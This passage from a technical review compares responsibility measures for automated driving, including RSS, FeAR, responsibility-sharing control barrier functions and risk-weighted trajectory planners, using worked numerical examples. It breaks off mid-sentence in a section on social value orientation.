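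The metrics still give different results in the other two cases. The driver who brakes gently breaks an RSS rule, but FeAR classifies her as courteous to the motorcyclist. The van that caused the swerve has a positive FeAR score, but under RSS it isn't responsible for the collision with the taxi.

The RSS baseline is ambiguous for a driver who brakes to frighten a tailgater, because RSS allows him to hold his speed or to brake at any rate up to 8 m/s². Braking at 7 m/s² scores 0.54 if the analyst expects him to hold his speed, but −0.20, which counts as courteous, if the analyst expects the hardest permitted braking.

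The no-collision proof is also of limited use here, because it makes the RSS responses a consistent set of expected moves only if the cars start at a safe distance, and in the child case they don't. If the following driver brakes at the expected 4 m/s², he avoids a collision during the window but hits the stopped car 0.7 s later, at about 4 m/s. The proof is therefore least useful when somebody has already broken a rule, and investigators will often face such cases.

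### How RSS interprets the duty of care

Tort law imposes a duty of reasonable care, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as careful is open to interpretation. It follows social norms that change over time, and courts clarify it gradually by deciding cases about past accidents. RSS replaces this standard with fixed assumptions about what other road users will do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three goals for an interpretation of the law. It should be sound, meaning it matches how people understand the law. It should be useful, meaning a car following it can drive in normal traffic. It should also be efficient to verify, so that engineers can prove a car complies.

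The case for RSS's soundness rests on common-sense examples and a proof that no crashes would happen if everyone complied. The examples are mostly convincing, but the proof is weak evidence of soundness. A rule that all cars must stay parked would also prevent every crash, yet people would not call a driver careless just for leaving a parking space. Showing that RSS matches people's understanding of the law would require comparing its results with the judgements of courts or the public. A mismatch seems likely for the driver who brakes to frighten a tailgater and for the child 12 m away.

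RSS has trouble with these cases partly because it was designed to be verifiable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to exclude rules under which a seemingly innocent action could lead, much later, to a crash that is the driver's fault. They therefore use conditions that a car can check at each moment from positions and speeds, which do not show whether someone braked out of fear, spite or concern for a child. Regulators could change the limits as norms change, but motives would still not affect the RSS assessment.

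Fixed limits also mean that a single number can decide who is responsible. Under RSS, a runner is responsible if he hits a car that entered his path at a safe distance. The RSS paper puts that distance at about 15 m for a runner moving at 10 km/h, but its own limits for pedestrians give a stopping distance of only about 5 m. If a car enters 10 m ahead of him, the driver is responsible under the first figure and the runner under the second. A court could consider the distance alongside the runner's age, the light and whether the driver sounded the horn.

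### What blame requires besides causation

Blame and liability depend on what people knew and why they acted, as well as on causal influence. The three cases also raise the questions of whether a person could have avoided the crash and what duty that person had.

RSS takes limited account of what a driver knew. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that drivers often defend themselves by saying they couldn't see the other person, and that a common reply is that they should have been more careful. Under RSS, the answer depends on when the other road user first became visible and which hidden dangers the driver could reasonably rule out, so a driver who was looking at his phone is not excused. FeAR takes no account of what drivers know.

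FeAR partly accounts for an agent's ability to avoid a crash, since the agent scores zero if nothing it did could have helped the other road user. But FeAR doesn't account for whether the agent could have made its expected move. If a car's brakes fail, FeAR still compares the car's motion with what it would have been if the brakes had worked.

RSS has a similar gap because it covers only nominal safety, which concerns the decisions of a system that is working correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish this from functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs. A car with failed brakes doesn't make the proper response, so it is responsible under the RSS definition, but the definition doesn't determine whether the owner, a mechanic or the manufacturer is at fault.

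Neither metric accounts for intention. If two drivers brake equally hard, each metric gives them the same result, even if one braked by accident and the other meant to cause a crash. This omission suits a causal measure like FeAR, but it means a FeAR score can't replace a judgement of blame. The omission is a more serious problem for RSS, which is meant to identify the responsible party.

Both metrics assign duties to a vehicle, RSS through the proper response and FeAR through the expected move. A partly automated car, however, has a human supervisor, software and a manufacturer. George and colleagues see it as an advantage that FeAR treats human and automated agents alike, because it can then cover mixed traffic. But when an automated car fails to brake and its driver fails to take over, both metrics treat the car as a single agent and do not divide the responsibility within it.

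### How people assign responsibility

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports an online experiment by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues in which participants mainly blamed the driver when a partly automated car crashed. According to TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, they did so even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. Beckers and colleagues consider it unreasonable for the public to expect drivers to stay alert and supervise the car at all times, because drivers have difficulty taking over at short notice.

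Blame seems to be simpler to assign when only one party is in control. Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, writes that the public blames the driver when a conventional car hits a pedestrian without mitigating circumstances, and the manufacturer when the car is fully autonomous.

These results make it harder to use public opinion to test a metric. If people blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably avoid, a metric that agreed with them would have the same error. Two members of the FeAR group, Cavalcante Siebert and Abbink, also worked on this study. Their principle that nobody is responsible for what they couldn't have prevented is closer to the study's conclusion than to its participants' judgements.

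In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied how people divide responsibility when a human and an automated system take turns driving. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated commutes on an 8-by-8 grid. In every commute, the car failed to reach the human's workplace on time, but there were no injuries or damage to judge.

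The human knew about road closures and where traffic jams might occur, while the automated system had information on which of these places were actually jammed. Neither had information about accidents until the car was next to them. At a random moment, the system prompted the human to say who should drive the rest of the way. Participants then rated how responsible each was for the late arrival, from 0 to 100.

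The commutes formed eight pairs. Within each pair, the car took the same route and the human made the same decision, but the traffic elsewhere differed. In one version, the opposite decision would have got the car there on time, and in the other the car would still have been late. If people judge responsibility by asking what would have happened had the human decided differently, they should hold the human more responsible in the first version.

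The average difference was 6.5 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.8. This suggests a modest effect, but the interval includes zero. Participants also held the human more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew at the time, but the quality of her decision did not affect the system's rating. Across all commutes, participants held the human more responsible than the system.

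Tsirtsis and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting the human's rating. Their main one is

r = α₁ + α₂E + α₃P + α₄EP

- E is how likely the human was to make the opposite decision, given her beliefs.
- P is the probability that the opposite decision would have got the car there on time.
- The four α values are weights fitted to the participants' ratings.

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simpler formula based only on how long the human had driven. For the automated system, the simple formula did better, correlating at 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a formula based on what would have happened without the system. The system's ratings varied little between commutes, so this second comparison is weaker evidence of how people reason.

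FeAR resembles P more than E because it compares an action with an alternative but ignores what the agent believed. For the human driver, a formula using E alone predicted participants' ratings much better than one using P alone. This suggests that FeAR would need information about a driver's beliefs to predict how responsible people hold that driver. The evidence is indirect because FeAR measures lost options, while the participants judged responsibility for late arrivals. A direct test would compare people's ratings of scenes such as the child case with FeAR scores and RSS results.

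Such a test would also have to allow for differences between people. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the formulas to each participant separately, driving time alone fit best for 21 of the 50. Their main formula performed best overall but was the best fit for only three participants.

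## Responsibility measures inside motion planning

A vehicle can also use a responsibility measure before it acts, to decide which of its possible movements to make. A typical motion planner repeats four steps many times during a drive:

1. It generates candidate trajectories from the vehicle's present position and speed.
2. It predicts where other road users will go.
3. It discards the candidates that break a rule and calculates a cost for each of the others.
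4. It picks the cheapest candidate, follows it for one time step and starts again.

### Constraints and costs

A hard constraint rules out trajectories, whereas a cost only ranks them, so the planner can still choose a penalized trajectory if it has a large enough advantage elsewhere. Suppose a car behind a cyclist has three options. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

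| Option | Delay (s) | Risk | Delay + 1,000 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 0 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Overtake slowly | 4 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Stay behind | 10 | 0.0002 | 10.2 |

If the planner minimises the cost in the last column, the car overtakes at once. Adding a constraint that forbids any risk above 0.002 rules out that option, and the car overtakes slowly instead. If the limit is 0.0001, no option satisfies it, so a planner with hard constraints needs a fallback. When RSS supervises a planner, the fallback is the RSS proper response.

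*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) measures what each element contributes by removing it. Removing the test that rejects infeasible trajectories raised collisions from 10 to 17, although the cars drove almost the same distance. Removing the cost term that rewards progress reduced collisions, but the cars moved forward much less. According to the paper, this reduction isn't evidence of greater safety, because a stalled car may never reach the place where a conflict would occur.

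A planner could use FeAR as a constraint, forbidding any action that scores above 0.5 towards anyone, or it could penalize higher scores in its objective function.

### Choosing an action with FeAR

George and colleagues demonstrated the second option in 2025, using agent 3 from their eight-agent near-gridlock as the ego agent. Agent 3 predicts the acceleration each other agent will choose. It checks a grid of its own possible accelerations, rules out those that would cause a collision, and calculates the FeAR score of each remaining action towards every other agent. It then combines each action's scores into one number and picks the action with the lowest number.

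Most actions are courteous towards some agents and assertive towards others, so the choice of action depends on how the scores are combined. The following scores are invented, and all four actions are collision-free.

| Action | Towards pedestrian | Towards cyclist | Towards van | Mean | Worst score | Agents restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.2 | 2 |
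| Brake gently | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swerve | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 2 |

Minimising the mean selects speeding up, because the pedestrian gains more than the cyclist and the van lose combined. Minimising the worst score selects gentle braking, which restricts everyone a little. George and colleagues connect this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. Minimising the number of agents restricted selects hard braking, even though this takes away half of the van's options. George and colleagues also consider maximising the courtesy towards any single agent, which here selects the swerve and ignores its effect on the other two.

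The table leaves out the expected move, which by definition scores zero towards everyone. That move might be unavailable because another agent is not making its own expected move and the two would collide. If it were available, it would beat all four actions on worst score and on the number of agents restricted. Choosing by either of those measures therefore tends to keep a vehicle close to the norm, while choosing by the mean allows it to restrict one agent for another's benefit.

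In the paper's scene, too, the different rules led to very different actions. The paper doesn't identify a best rule, and its demonstration couldn't, because it covers one decision in one constructed scene. Agent 3 also has no destination in this calculation. A working planner would have to balance the FeAR scores against progress and comfort, using weights that someone would have to set.

### Predictions and computing cost

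An investigator reviewing a recording can calculate FeAR without a model of how people behave, but a planner has to predict the other agents' actions. In the demonstration, agent 3's predictions are correct, so the paper doesn't show how prediction errors would affect the agent's choice.

A vehicle's FeAR score towards a pedestrian doesn't depend on what she does, so errors in predicting her movement don't change the score. If the two are alone, the planner needs to predict her movement only to rule out collisions. When other agents are present, the planner also needs to predict their moves, because those affect the score.

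Causal overdetermination is also a bigger problem when vehicles plan with FeAR. Suppose two cars could each block a pedestrian's only way across a road. If each planner predicts that the other car will block the way, both cars get a FeAR score of zero for driving on, and neither has a reason to hold back. Group FeAR would detect the joint effect, but it needs even more computation.

Even the individual scores are slow to compute. George and colleagues say the published version takes a lot of computation and is not ideal for real-time use, though they give no running times. For a rough count, suppose there are eight agents, the 288 action cells from the earlier example, a time window with ten intervals, and an ego agent that also considers 288 actions. For each of these actions, the planner must test 288 cells for each of seven affected agents, or about 580,000 cells in all. Each test compares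 a path with those of seven other agents in up to ten intervals, so one decision takes up to 41 million comparisons.

Only the ego agent's path changes from one candidate to the next, so much of this work is repeated, and a better implementation could reuse it. As with the grid version, George and colleagues suggest using FeAR scores to train a faster method, such as the control barrier functions described next.

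### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far a system is from danger. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. To qualify, there must always be some available control that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts safe and always satisfies this condition stays safe. A safety filter uses the condition as a hard constraint by taking the control that the planner wants and changing it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

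For example, two robots face each other 2 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each has a desired speed of 1 m/s toward the other and can change its speed instantly. Let h be the squared distance minus 1, and let α(h) = h. At 2 m, h is 3, and a closing speed of c changes it at a rate of −4c. The condition is therefore −4c ≥ −3, which limits the closing speed to 0.75 m/s. The desired speeds add up to a closing speed of 2 m/s, so one or both robots must slow down.

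The condition doesn't determine which robot should slow down. A robot that plans for the worst case must allow for the other continuing toward it at 1 m/s, so it has to back away at 0.25 m/s. If both robots plan this way, both back away, although neither has that as its goal.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, divide the condition among the agents instead. Agent i must satisfy

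cᵢ + (α(h) + c₀)/N ≥ γᵢ

- cᵢ is the rate at which agent i's own control changes h.
- c₀ is the rate at which h would change if nobody applied any control.
- N is the number of agents.
- γᵢ is agent i's responsibility: zero for an even share, positive for more and negative for less.

The γ values must add up to at least zero. Adding the inequalities for all the agents then gives the original condition, so the system stays safe if each agent satisfies its own inequality. With even shares, each robot may approach at up to 0.375 m/s. If one has a γ of 0.5 and the other −0.5, their limits are 0.25 and 0.5 m/s, which again add up to 0.75.

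Responsibility here means an agent's share of the work of staying safe. Cosner and colleagues learn it from recorded Boston traffic, using a neural network that takes in a map image and the states of two vehicles. Because a recording can't show whether a driver slowed down by choice or out of necessity, they look for the highest γ values that the recorded driving still mostly satisfies.

The results are intuitive. A car behind another has more responsibility than the car in front, and a car waiting at an intersection has more than one already crossing.

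Tests of the method compared three versions of the safety filter in 120 simulated scenarios of 10 s each. The acceleration from a model of human driving was increased by 1 m/s² to make the driving irresponsible.

| Result | Worst-case assumption | Even shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered | 290 | 309 | 308 |
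| Recorded driving that breaks the constraint | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |

With learned shares, the car covered 6% more distance than under the worst-case assumption and spent about a third as much time off the road. The evidence on safety is much weaker, because the percentages correspond to 1, 3 and 1 of the 120 scenarios, and the difference between learned and even shares could easily be chance. The comparison includes no measure of comfort.

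The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the proof, because the other drivers don't know their γ values and may not do what those values require. Cosner and colleagues also let the filter violate the constraint, with a penalty, when no control satisfies it.

### Responsibility as willingness to give way

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, keep the safety condition whole and ask how far each agent departs from what it wanted to do. Their model chooses everyone's controls together by minimising

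Σ γᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢᵈᵉˢ‖²

subject to that condition, where uᵢ is what agent i does and uᵢᵈᵉˢ is what it wanted to do. The full version adds a small penalty on large controls and also allows violations at a cost. The γ values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They work in the opposite direction from those of Cosner and colleagues: a low γ makes it cheap for an agent to change course, so that agent is more responsible.

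The two robots have to reduce their closing speed by 1.25 m/s. If their γ values are 0.2 and 0.8, and we ignore the extra terms, the first slows by 1 m/s and stops, and the second slows by 0.25 m/s.

Remy and colleagues use this calculation to learn γ from recordings. They start with a guess for γ, compare the predicted controls with the recorded ones, and adjust γ to reduce the difference. The method is "differentiable" because they can calculate how a small change in γ would change the predicted controls. In artificial data with two and six agents, the method recovered the γ values they had used to create the data.

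Applying the method to real people also requires knowing how each person wanted to move. Suppose a recording shows the first robot standing still while the second approaches at 0.75 m/s. If both had a desired speed of 1 m/s, the first did most of the giving way. If the first robot's desired speed was zero, the second did all of it. Remy and colleagues used a handmade rule to estimate what drivers want, and they regard finding a better rule as an open problem.

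Remy and colleagues applied the method to pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. It assigned more responsibility to the slower car, even when that car was ahead, because in most recordings the faster car overtook and the slower one let it. This is nearly the reverse of what Cosner and colleagues found, although the situations differ. Both methods learn which driver usually gives way, and that isn't always the driver who should. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, some drivers went first and others yielded, and the method gave both cars equal responsibility in every position. Remy and colleagues haven't yet used the learned values to control a vehicle.

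George and colleagues criticise both methods for counting an agent as responsible if it departs from its best path to make room for others, and for being unable to ascribe responsibility for past interactions. The first criticism fits the method of Remy and colleagues well, but not that of Cosner and colleagues, whose γ is a share of a safety constraint.

The second point is too strong. Cosner and colleagues analyse two crashes by checking which vehicle broke its constraint and by how much. In one crash, a car turns onto a road in front of another car, which keeps accelerating. They call the turn irresponsible but find the accelerating driver ultimately culpable, and they admit that their reading is subjective. Their method can therefore assign responsibility for past events, much as RSS does, by comparing conduct with a standard. George and colleagues are right that the method doesn't test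 what difference each driver's action made.

### Reachable sets and the distribution of risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use responsibility to decide whose risk should count for less. Their planner uses a neural network to predict how other road users will move, and estimates the risk to each person involved for every candidate trajectory. Its harm estimates are based on American crash records and take into account speeds, masses, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, but not age or gender.

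The planner sorts the candidates into four levels of validity and considers only the highest level that contains any. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, so the limit acts as a constraint as long as something better exists. Among valid trajectories, the planner minimises a cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If none is valid, it considers only the risk part:

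J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M depends on the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- J_R adds up each road user's risk multiplied by that person's responsibility r, which is at least 0 and always below 1.
- The w values are weights.

Suppose one trajectory puts a risk of 0.020 on a pedestrian who has run into the road illegally and 0.010 on a cyclist. Another puts 0.010 on the pedestrian and 0.018 on the cyclist. The second has the lower total, 0.028 against 0.030. If the pedestrian's r is 0.5, only half of the pedestrian's risk counts, and the totals become 0.020 for the first trajectory and 0.023 for the second. If we leave aside J_E and J_M, the planner now chooses the first trajectory, which puts twice as much risk on the pedestrian as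 the second.

To determine r, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, the area they could reach by a given time within physical limits and traffic rules. A road user isn't responsible under the traffic rules for a possible collision inside this set. If the collision is outside the set but physically possible, they would have to break a rule to reach it. Motor vehicles also get a small r for their mass alone, and a car that could hit another from behind gets a small r for its position. The paper doesn't specify how large r should be for each kind of violation.

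The printed formula contains an error. J_B divides by the number of road users, but J_R doesn't. With four road users and an r of 0.5, J_B adds a quarter of a person's risk and J_R subtracts half of it, so together they would reward the planner for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the shared weight w_B is meant to prevent this, so they presumably intended to divide J_R as well.

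They compared their planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to its own vehicle, and with one that ignores risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, their planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, but slightly more on its own vehicle. They left the responsibility term out of this evaluation because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle. The results therefore support distributing risk more fairly, but they aren't evidence for or against discounting the risk of people who break rules.

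That discount is also the hardest part to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that it discourages people from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop. They also acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and that a planner has limited information.

George and colleagues object that this approach depends on probabilities and that reachable sets describe only where someone ends up, not how they got there. The planner needs probabilities to calculate risk, but not to decide whether a collision lies inside a reachable set. FeAR also needs predictions once a planner uses it. On the second objection, George and colleagues concede that each end point in their own version corresponds to only one action. The advantage they claim would appear only if FeAR allowed accelerations to vary within the time window. They also see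 the two approaches as compatible and suggest adding FeAR to the planner's cost function.

### Policies trained with responsibility measures

A driving policy can learn from a responsibility measure during training and then drive without calculating it. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and a badly designed reward can teach it to crash. For example, if a policy loses 0.1 points for every time step without progress and 10 points for a collision, it loses fewer points by hitting an obstacle than by waiting more than 100 steps for the road to clear.

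In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) penalise the risky driving that comes before a collision as well as the collision itself. The penalty for risk is greatest when two vehicles are about to touch and falls almost to zero at a desired clearance. They calculate it both for a fixed clearance typical of human drivers and for an RSS-based clearance that depends on the vehicles' motion. They don't penalise long waits, and they give comfort less weight than progress or risk.

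At intersections without traffic lights, the reward that includes RSS reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with other rewards, and the cars also made more progress. Several parts of the reward changed at once, so the improvement isn't necessarily due to RSS. The RSS guarantee also no longer holds, because the safe distance is one term among several in the reward, and the policy may leave a short gap to make more progress.

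In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train several automated vehicles to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. They define an agent's responsibility as the extra risk its action creates compared with a safe reference policy, based on the worst of the predicted outcomes. If an action creates a risk of 0.05 and the reference policy would have created 0.02, the agent's responsibility is 0.03. If the action is safer than the reference, the agent's responsibility is zero.

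The comparison resembles FeAR's, but it uses the reference policy instead of the expected move and measures collision risk instead of lost options. Unlike FeAR, it also models how others would respond. The training method then requires each responsible vehicle to reduce its risk, but by no more than it can, and checks that all of them can make these reductions together.

In dense traffic, crashes fell by 56% and successful merges rose by 66% relative to the best competing method on each measure. These changes are relative, so a 56% fall could take the crash rate from 50% to 22% or from 5% to 2.2%. Teng and colleagues also reward cooperation and model which vehicles influence each other, so the figures don't isolate the effect of assigning responsibility. After training, the vehicles drive without the models that calculate influence and risk. Their policies therefore only approximate the responsibility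 measure, and may do so badly in situations that were rare in training.

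## Why limits on restricting others do not amount to social intentions

A planner that uses RSS or FeAR can keep a vehicle from endangering other people or taking away their room. It is less clear that it can make the vehicle help them. A negative constraint is a rule or penalty that says what an agent must not do to others, while a positive social intention is an aim to bring about something that another person wants or needs. There is a short argument that RSS and FeAR provide only the constraints:

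1. RSS and FeAR forbid or penalise endangering or restricting other road users.
2. Many different actions satisfy them, including never setting off.
3. Neither represents what another person is trying to do.
4. Neither can therefore select the action that would help that person.

The conclusion mostly holds, but the premises are too simple, because one RSS rule requires action and courtesy improves a vehicle's FeAR score.

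### RSS as obligations and permissions

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate part of RSS into deontic logic to find out what follows from it. They distinguish four statements about a lane change: the car will change lanes, it can, it sees to it that it does, and it ought to. Logics of necessity can't express the last one, because whatever is necessarily true is true, but drivers often fail to do what they ought to.

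They use a logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty developed. It works like this:

1. The future is a tree. Each branch is one complete course of events and has a value.
2. Choosing an action rules out some branches. An agent sees to something if it is true on every branch that its action leaves open.
3. An action is optimal unless some other action is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better.
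4. An agent ought to see to something if every optimal action guarantees it. It has permission for something if it has no obligation to ensure the opposite.

Suppose a car wants to join a lane, and its designer gives the possible outcomes these values, where 0 is a collision:

| Action | Other driver slows down | Other driver keeps his speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 2 |
| Merge into a safe gap | 4 | 3 |
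| Force a way in | 3 | 0 |

Merging into a safe gap is best whatever the other driver does, so it is the only optimal action. It never ends in a collision, so the car ought to see to it that there is no collision. If the designer raises the value of forcing a way in from 3 to 6, that action becomes optimal too, because it is best when the other driver slows down. Since it can end in a collision, the car no longer has an obligation to avoid one.

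Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same effect in a model of a motorway controller. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield became optimal, the car was permitted to drive aggressively and was no longer obliged to avoid colliding in the next step. Obligations in this logic depend on the values used. Those values could include other people's aims, but none of the five RSS rules refers to such aims.

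They formalised the first three of the five rules and left out the other two, on poor visibility and avoidable crashes, as too vague. Right of way was the hardest to formalise. In their first version, a car must not proceed unless everyone else gives way. But a car sliding into a junction on a wet road can't help proceeding, so it would be obliged to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced this with a rule that a car without right of way does not proceed. The new rule seems to have the same flaw, because a sliding car could comply only by ensuring that it had right of way.

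They also noticed that traffic would come to a standstill if everyone only avoided taking right of way, so they added a positive duty to give it to somebody. This is the nearest their version of RSS comes to requiring help, but the duty belongs to the group of road users as a whole. They leave for future work how such a duty passes to individual members. The group also fulfils the duty no matter who goes first. If an ambulance and an empty van reach a junction together, letting the van through is enough.

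The RSS paper also says that a driver who wants to change lanes shouldn't have to wait for a gap that affects nobody. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat this as a permission to drive assertively. By "assertively" they mean seeking right of way politely, not taking away others' options as in FeAR. A car doesn't have to use a permission, so one that always waits for the perfect gap is annoying but breaks none of its own rules.

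Finally, they derived a consequence that they consider undesirable. RSS makes a car responsible only for crashes that it is part of. Suppose a car could cause a crash between two others by braking repeatedly, so that the car behind it has to brake and is hit by a third. Refraining from causing the crash means seeing to it that one doesn't cause it. In this logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing. RSS allows the car not to refrain, so it allows the car to cause the crash.

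The derivation is a little too strong, because "seeing to" a crash means guaranteeing it whatever the other drivers do, and repeated braking rarely guarantees a crash. But the conclusion doesn't need that step, because RSS assigns no responsibility to a car that sets up a collision between two others without colliding itself. Since RSS doesn't forbid even this, it doesn't require a car to help two other people get where they are going.

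### The duty to avoid a crash

The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which *Algorithmic Ethics* leaves out, is an objection to this claim. It requires a driver to avoid a crash if he can do so without causing another one. This duty to act can benefit the person whose mistake created the danger.

It even applies to a stationary car. The RSS limits used for the three cases of disputed fault are a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². Under these limits, a driver approaching a stationary car from behind at 8 m/s reaches an unsafe distance at 15.7 m and should start braking half a second later, at 11.7 m. If he keeps his speed instead, but the road ahead is clear and the stationary car pulls away at that moment at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 1 m and then grows again. The distance is safe again a little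 over 4 s after the car pulls away.

If the stationary car plans far enough ahead, this counts as a legal evasive manoeuvre under the definition by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so the car has to make it. The basic proper response never requires a driver to make room for someone behind, but the fifth rule can. "Never setting off" therefore complies with RSS only while nobody is about to hit the car.

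RSS therefore requires some actions as well as forbidding others, but this duty to act is narrow. It begins only when the situation is already dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. It covers only crashes that would involve the car itself, so a car has no duty to prevent a collision between two others, even if it could. The car plans its manoeuvre from a simple prediction of the other driver's motion that ignores where that driver wants to go.

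The fifth rule serves other people's desire not to be in a crash. RSS can rely on the assumption that everyone wants this, without any other information about them. In the single-lane case, Hasuo argues informally that a proper response satisfies the fifth rule because it prevents a collision. The rule requires action, but its purpose is still to prevent harm.

### Standing still under FeAR

Under FeAR, a car that never sets off scores zero towards everyone if it was expected to stay, but it can count as assertive if it was expected to drive on.

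In the lane example with two agents, the rear agent has four options when the front agent stays. If both were supposed to move one cell to the right, the rear agent would have had five options, so the front agent's score for staying is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. If both were supposed to move two cells, the rear agent would have had six, and the score rises to (6 − 4)/6 ≈ 0.33. A planner that minimises FeAR can therefore lower the score by moving a car that blocks someone who could otherwise drive on.

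RSS has nothing equivalent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to allow normal driving, but this requirement applies to the people who write the rules and choose the limits. It doesn't oblige a car to use the room it has.

### Credit for courtesy

FeAR also gives courteous actions negative scores, which George and colleagues consider an advantage over RSS. A planner that minimises the score will search for such actions, so it does more than avoid doing harm. This is a serious objection to calling FeAR a negative constraint.

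The trouble is that FeAR rewards the number of options and ignores what they are for. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb and wants to cross the road. A delivery robot is waiting nearby, and its expected move is to stay there, which would leave her ten options. The robot is late, so its planner rules out waiting and compares two other actions:

| Action | Her options | Can she cross now? | FeAR score |
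|---|---|---|---|
| X: drive along the gutter in front of her | 8 | No | (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2 |
| Y: pull up on the pavement beside her | 5 | Yes | (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 |

X removes only two of her options, but she wants one of them. Y removes five, all of them ways of walking along the pavement that she doesn't need. A planner that minimises FeAR chooses X, so she has to wait.

The same thing can happen when both actions are courteous. If the expected move would leave the pedestrian four options, an action that leaves her six, including crossing, scores −0.5. An action that leaves her seven, but not crossing, scores −0.75, so the planner prefers it. The second action is more courteous by FeAR's measure, but the pedestrian would probably prefer the first because it lets her cross.

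Changing how the planner combines scores for several people doesn't help, because there is only one person here and the information about what she wants is missing before any scores are combined. The robot's score towards her doesn't depend on the move she makes or the move expected of her. The continuous version uses her speed and direction, which are good clues to where she is going, but only to work out where she could go. When George and colleagues use the social force model to set expected moves, they describe people as attracted to a goal. But each person's goal affects only their own expected move, so the pedestrian's goal still doesn't affect the robot's score towards her.

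The expected move can account for what a person wants in some cases. If vehicles are expected to stop for anyone waiting at a crossing, a car that drives on and blocks that person's way gets a positive score. This is probably how FeAR would do the most good in practice. But whoever wrote the norm has then supplied the assumption that people at crossings want to cross. The expected move can depend only on the agents' positions and speeds and the layout of the scene, so the method is limited to places where these show what someone wants. At an ordinary kerb, a person who wants to cross may look exactly the same as one who is waiting for a bus.

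### Weighting options by what a person wants

A natural fix is to weight each option by the probability that it is the one she wants. The score is then the total weight of the options that the robot's action removes. Let p be the probability that she wants to cross now, with the remaining probability split equally among the other nine options. X removes crossing and one other option, so its score is p + (1 − p)/9. Y removes five of the others, so its score is 5(1 − p)/9.

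| Probability that she wants to cross now | Score of X | Score of Y | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 | X |
| 31% | 0.38 | 0.38 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.28 | Y |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.06 | Y |

The row for 10% gives the ordinary FeAR scores, because all ten options are then equally likely. So when an action only removes options, FeAR is the probability that it blocks what someone wants, as judged by an observer who has no idea what that is. This makes FeAR a sensible measure for a robot that has no information about the people around it, but it goes wrong when the robot could have had better information. Here the robot should switch to Y once it estimates about a one in three chance that she wants to cross.

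FeAR leaves the definition of a feasible action open, so one could count only the actions that take her towards her goal. If crossing now is the only such action, X scores 1 and Y scores 0.

Either version needs a list of things she might want and a way to estimate their probabilities from what the robot can observe. It also needs a longer time window, because few goals can be reached in one or two seconds. An action that blocks the crossing now may leave it clear three seconds later, and she may not mind waiting that long. The weights would have to reflect both where she is going and how much a delay matters to her.

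Adding weights would also remove one of FeAR's main advantages, that the score needs no model of how people behave. Two investigators could agree on every position and acceleration in a recording and still disagree about the score because they disagree about what the pedestrian wanted. This is a serious drawback for an investigation but a smaller one for a planner, which already has to predict what others will do.

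### Methods that include other people's aims

Other methods start from what people want. One uses social value orientation, a concept from psychology for how much weight someone gives to another person's outcome compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) applied it to driving in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*. The usual formula is

U = cos φ · R_self + sin φ · R_other

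where R_self is the agent's own reward, R_other is the other person's reward, and φ is the agent's orientation. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it counts both rewards equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other person.

Applied to the robot, with each reward equal to minus the delay in seconds, the formula might work with these invented values:

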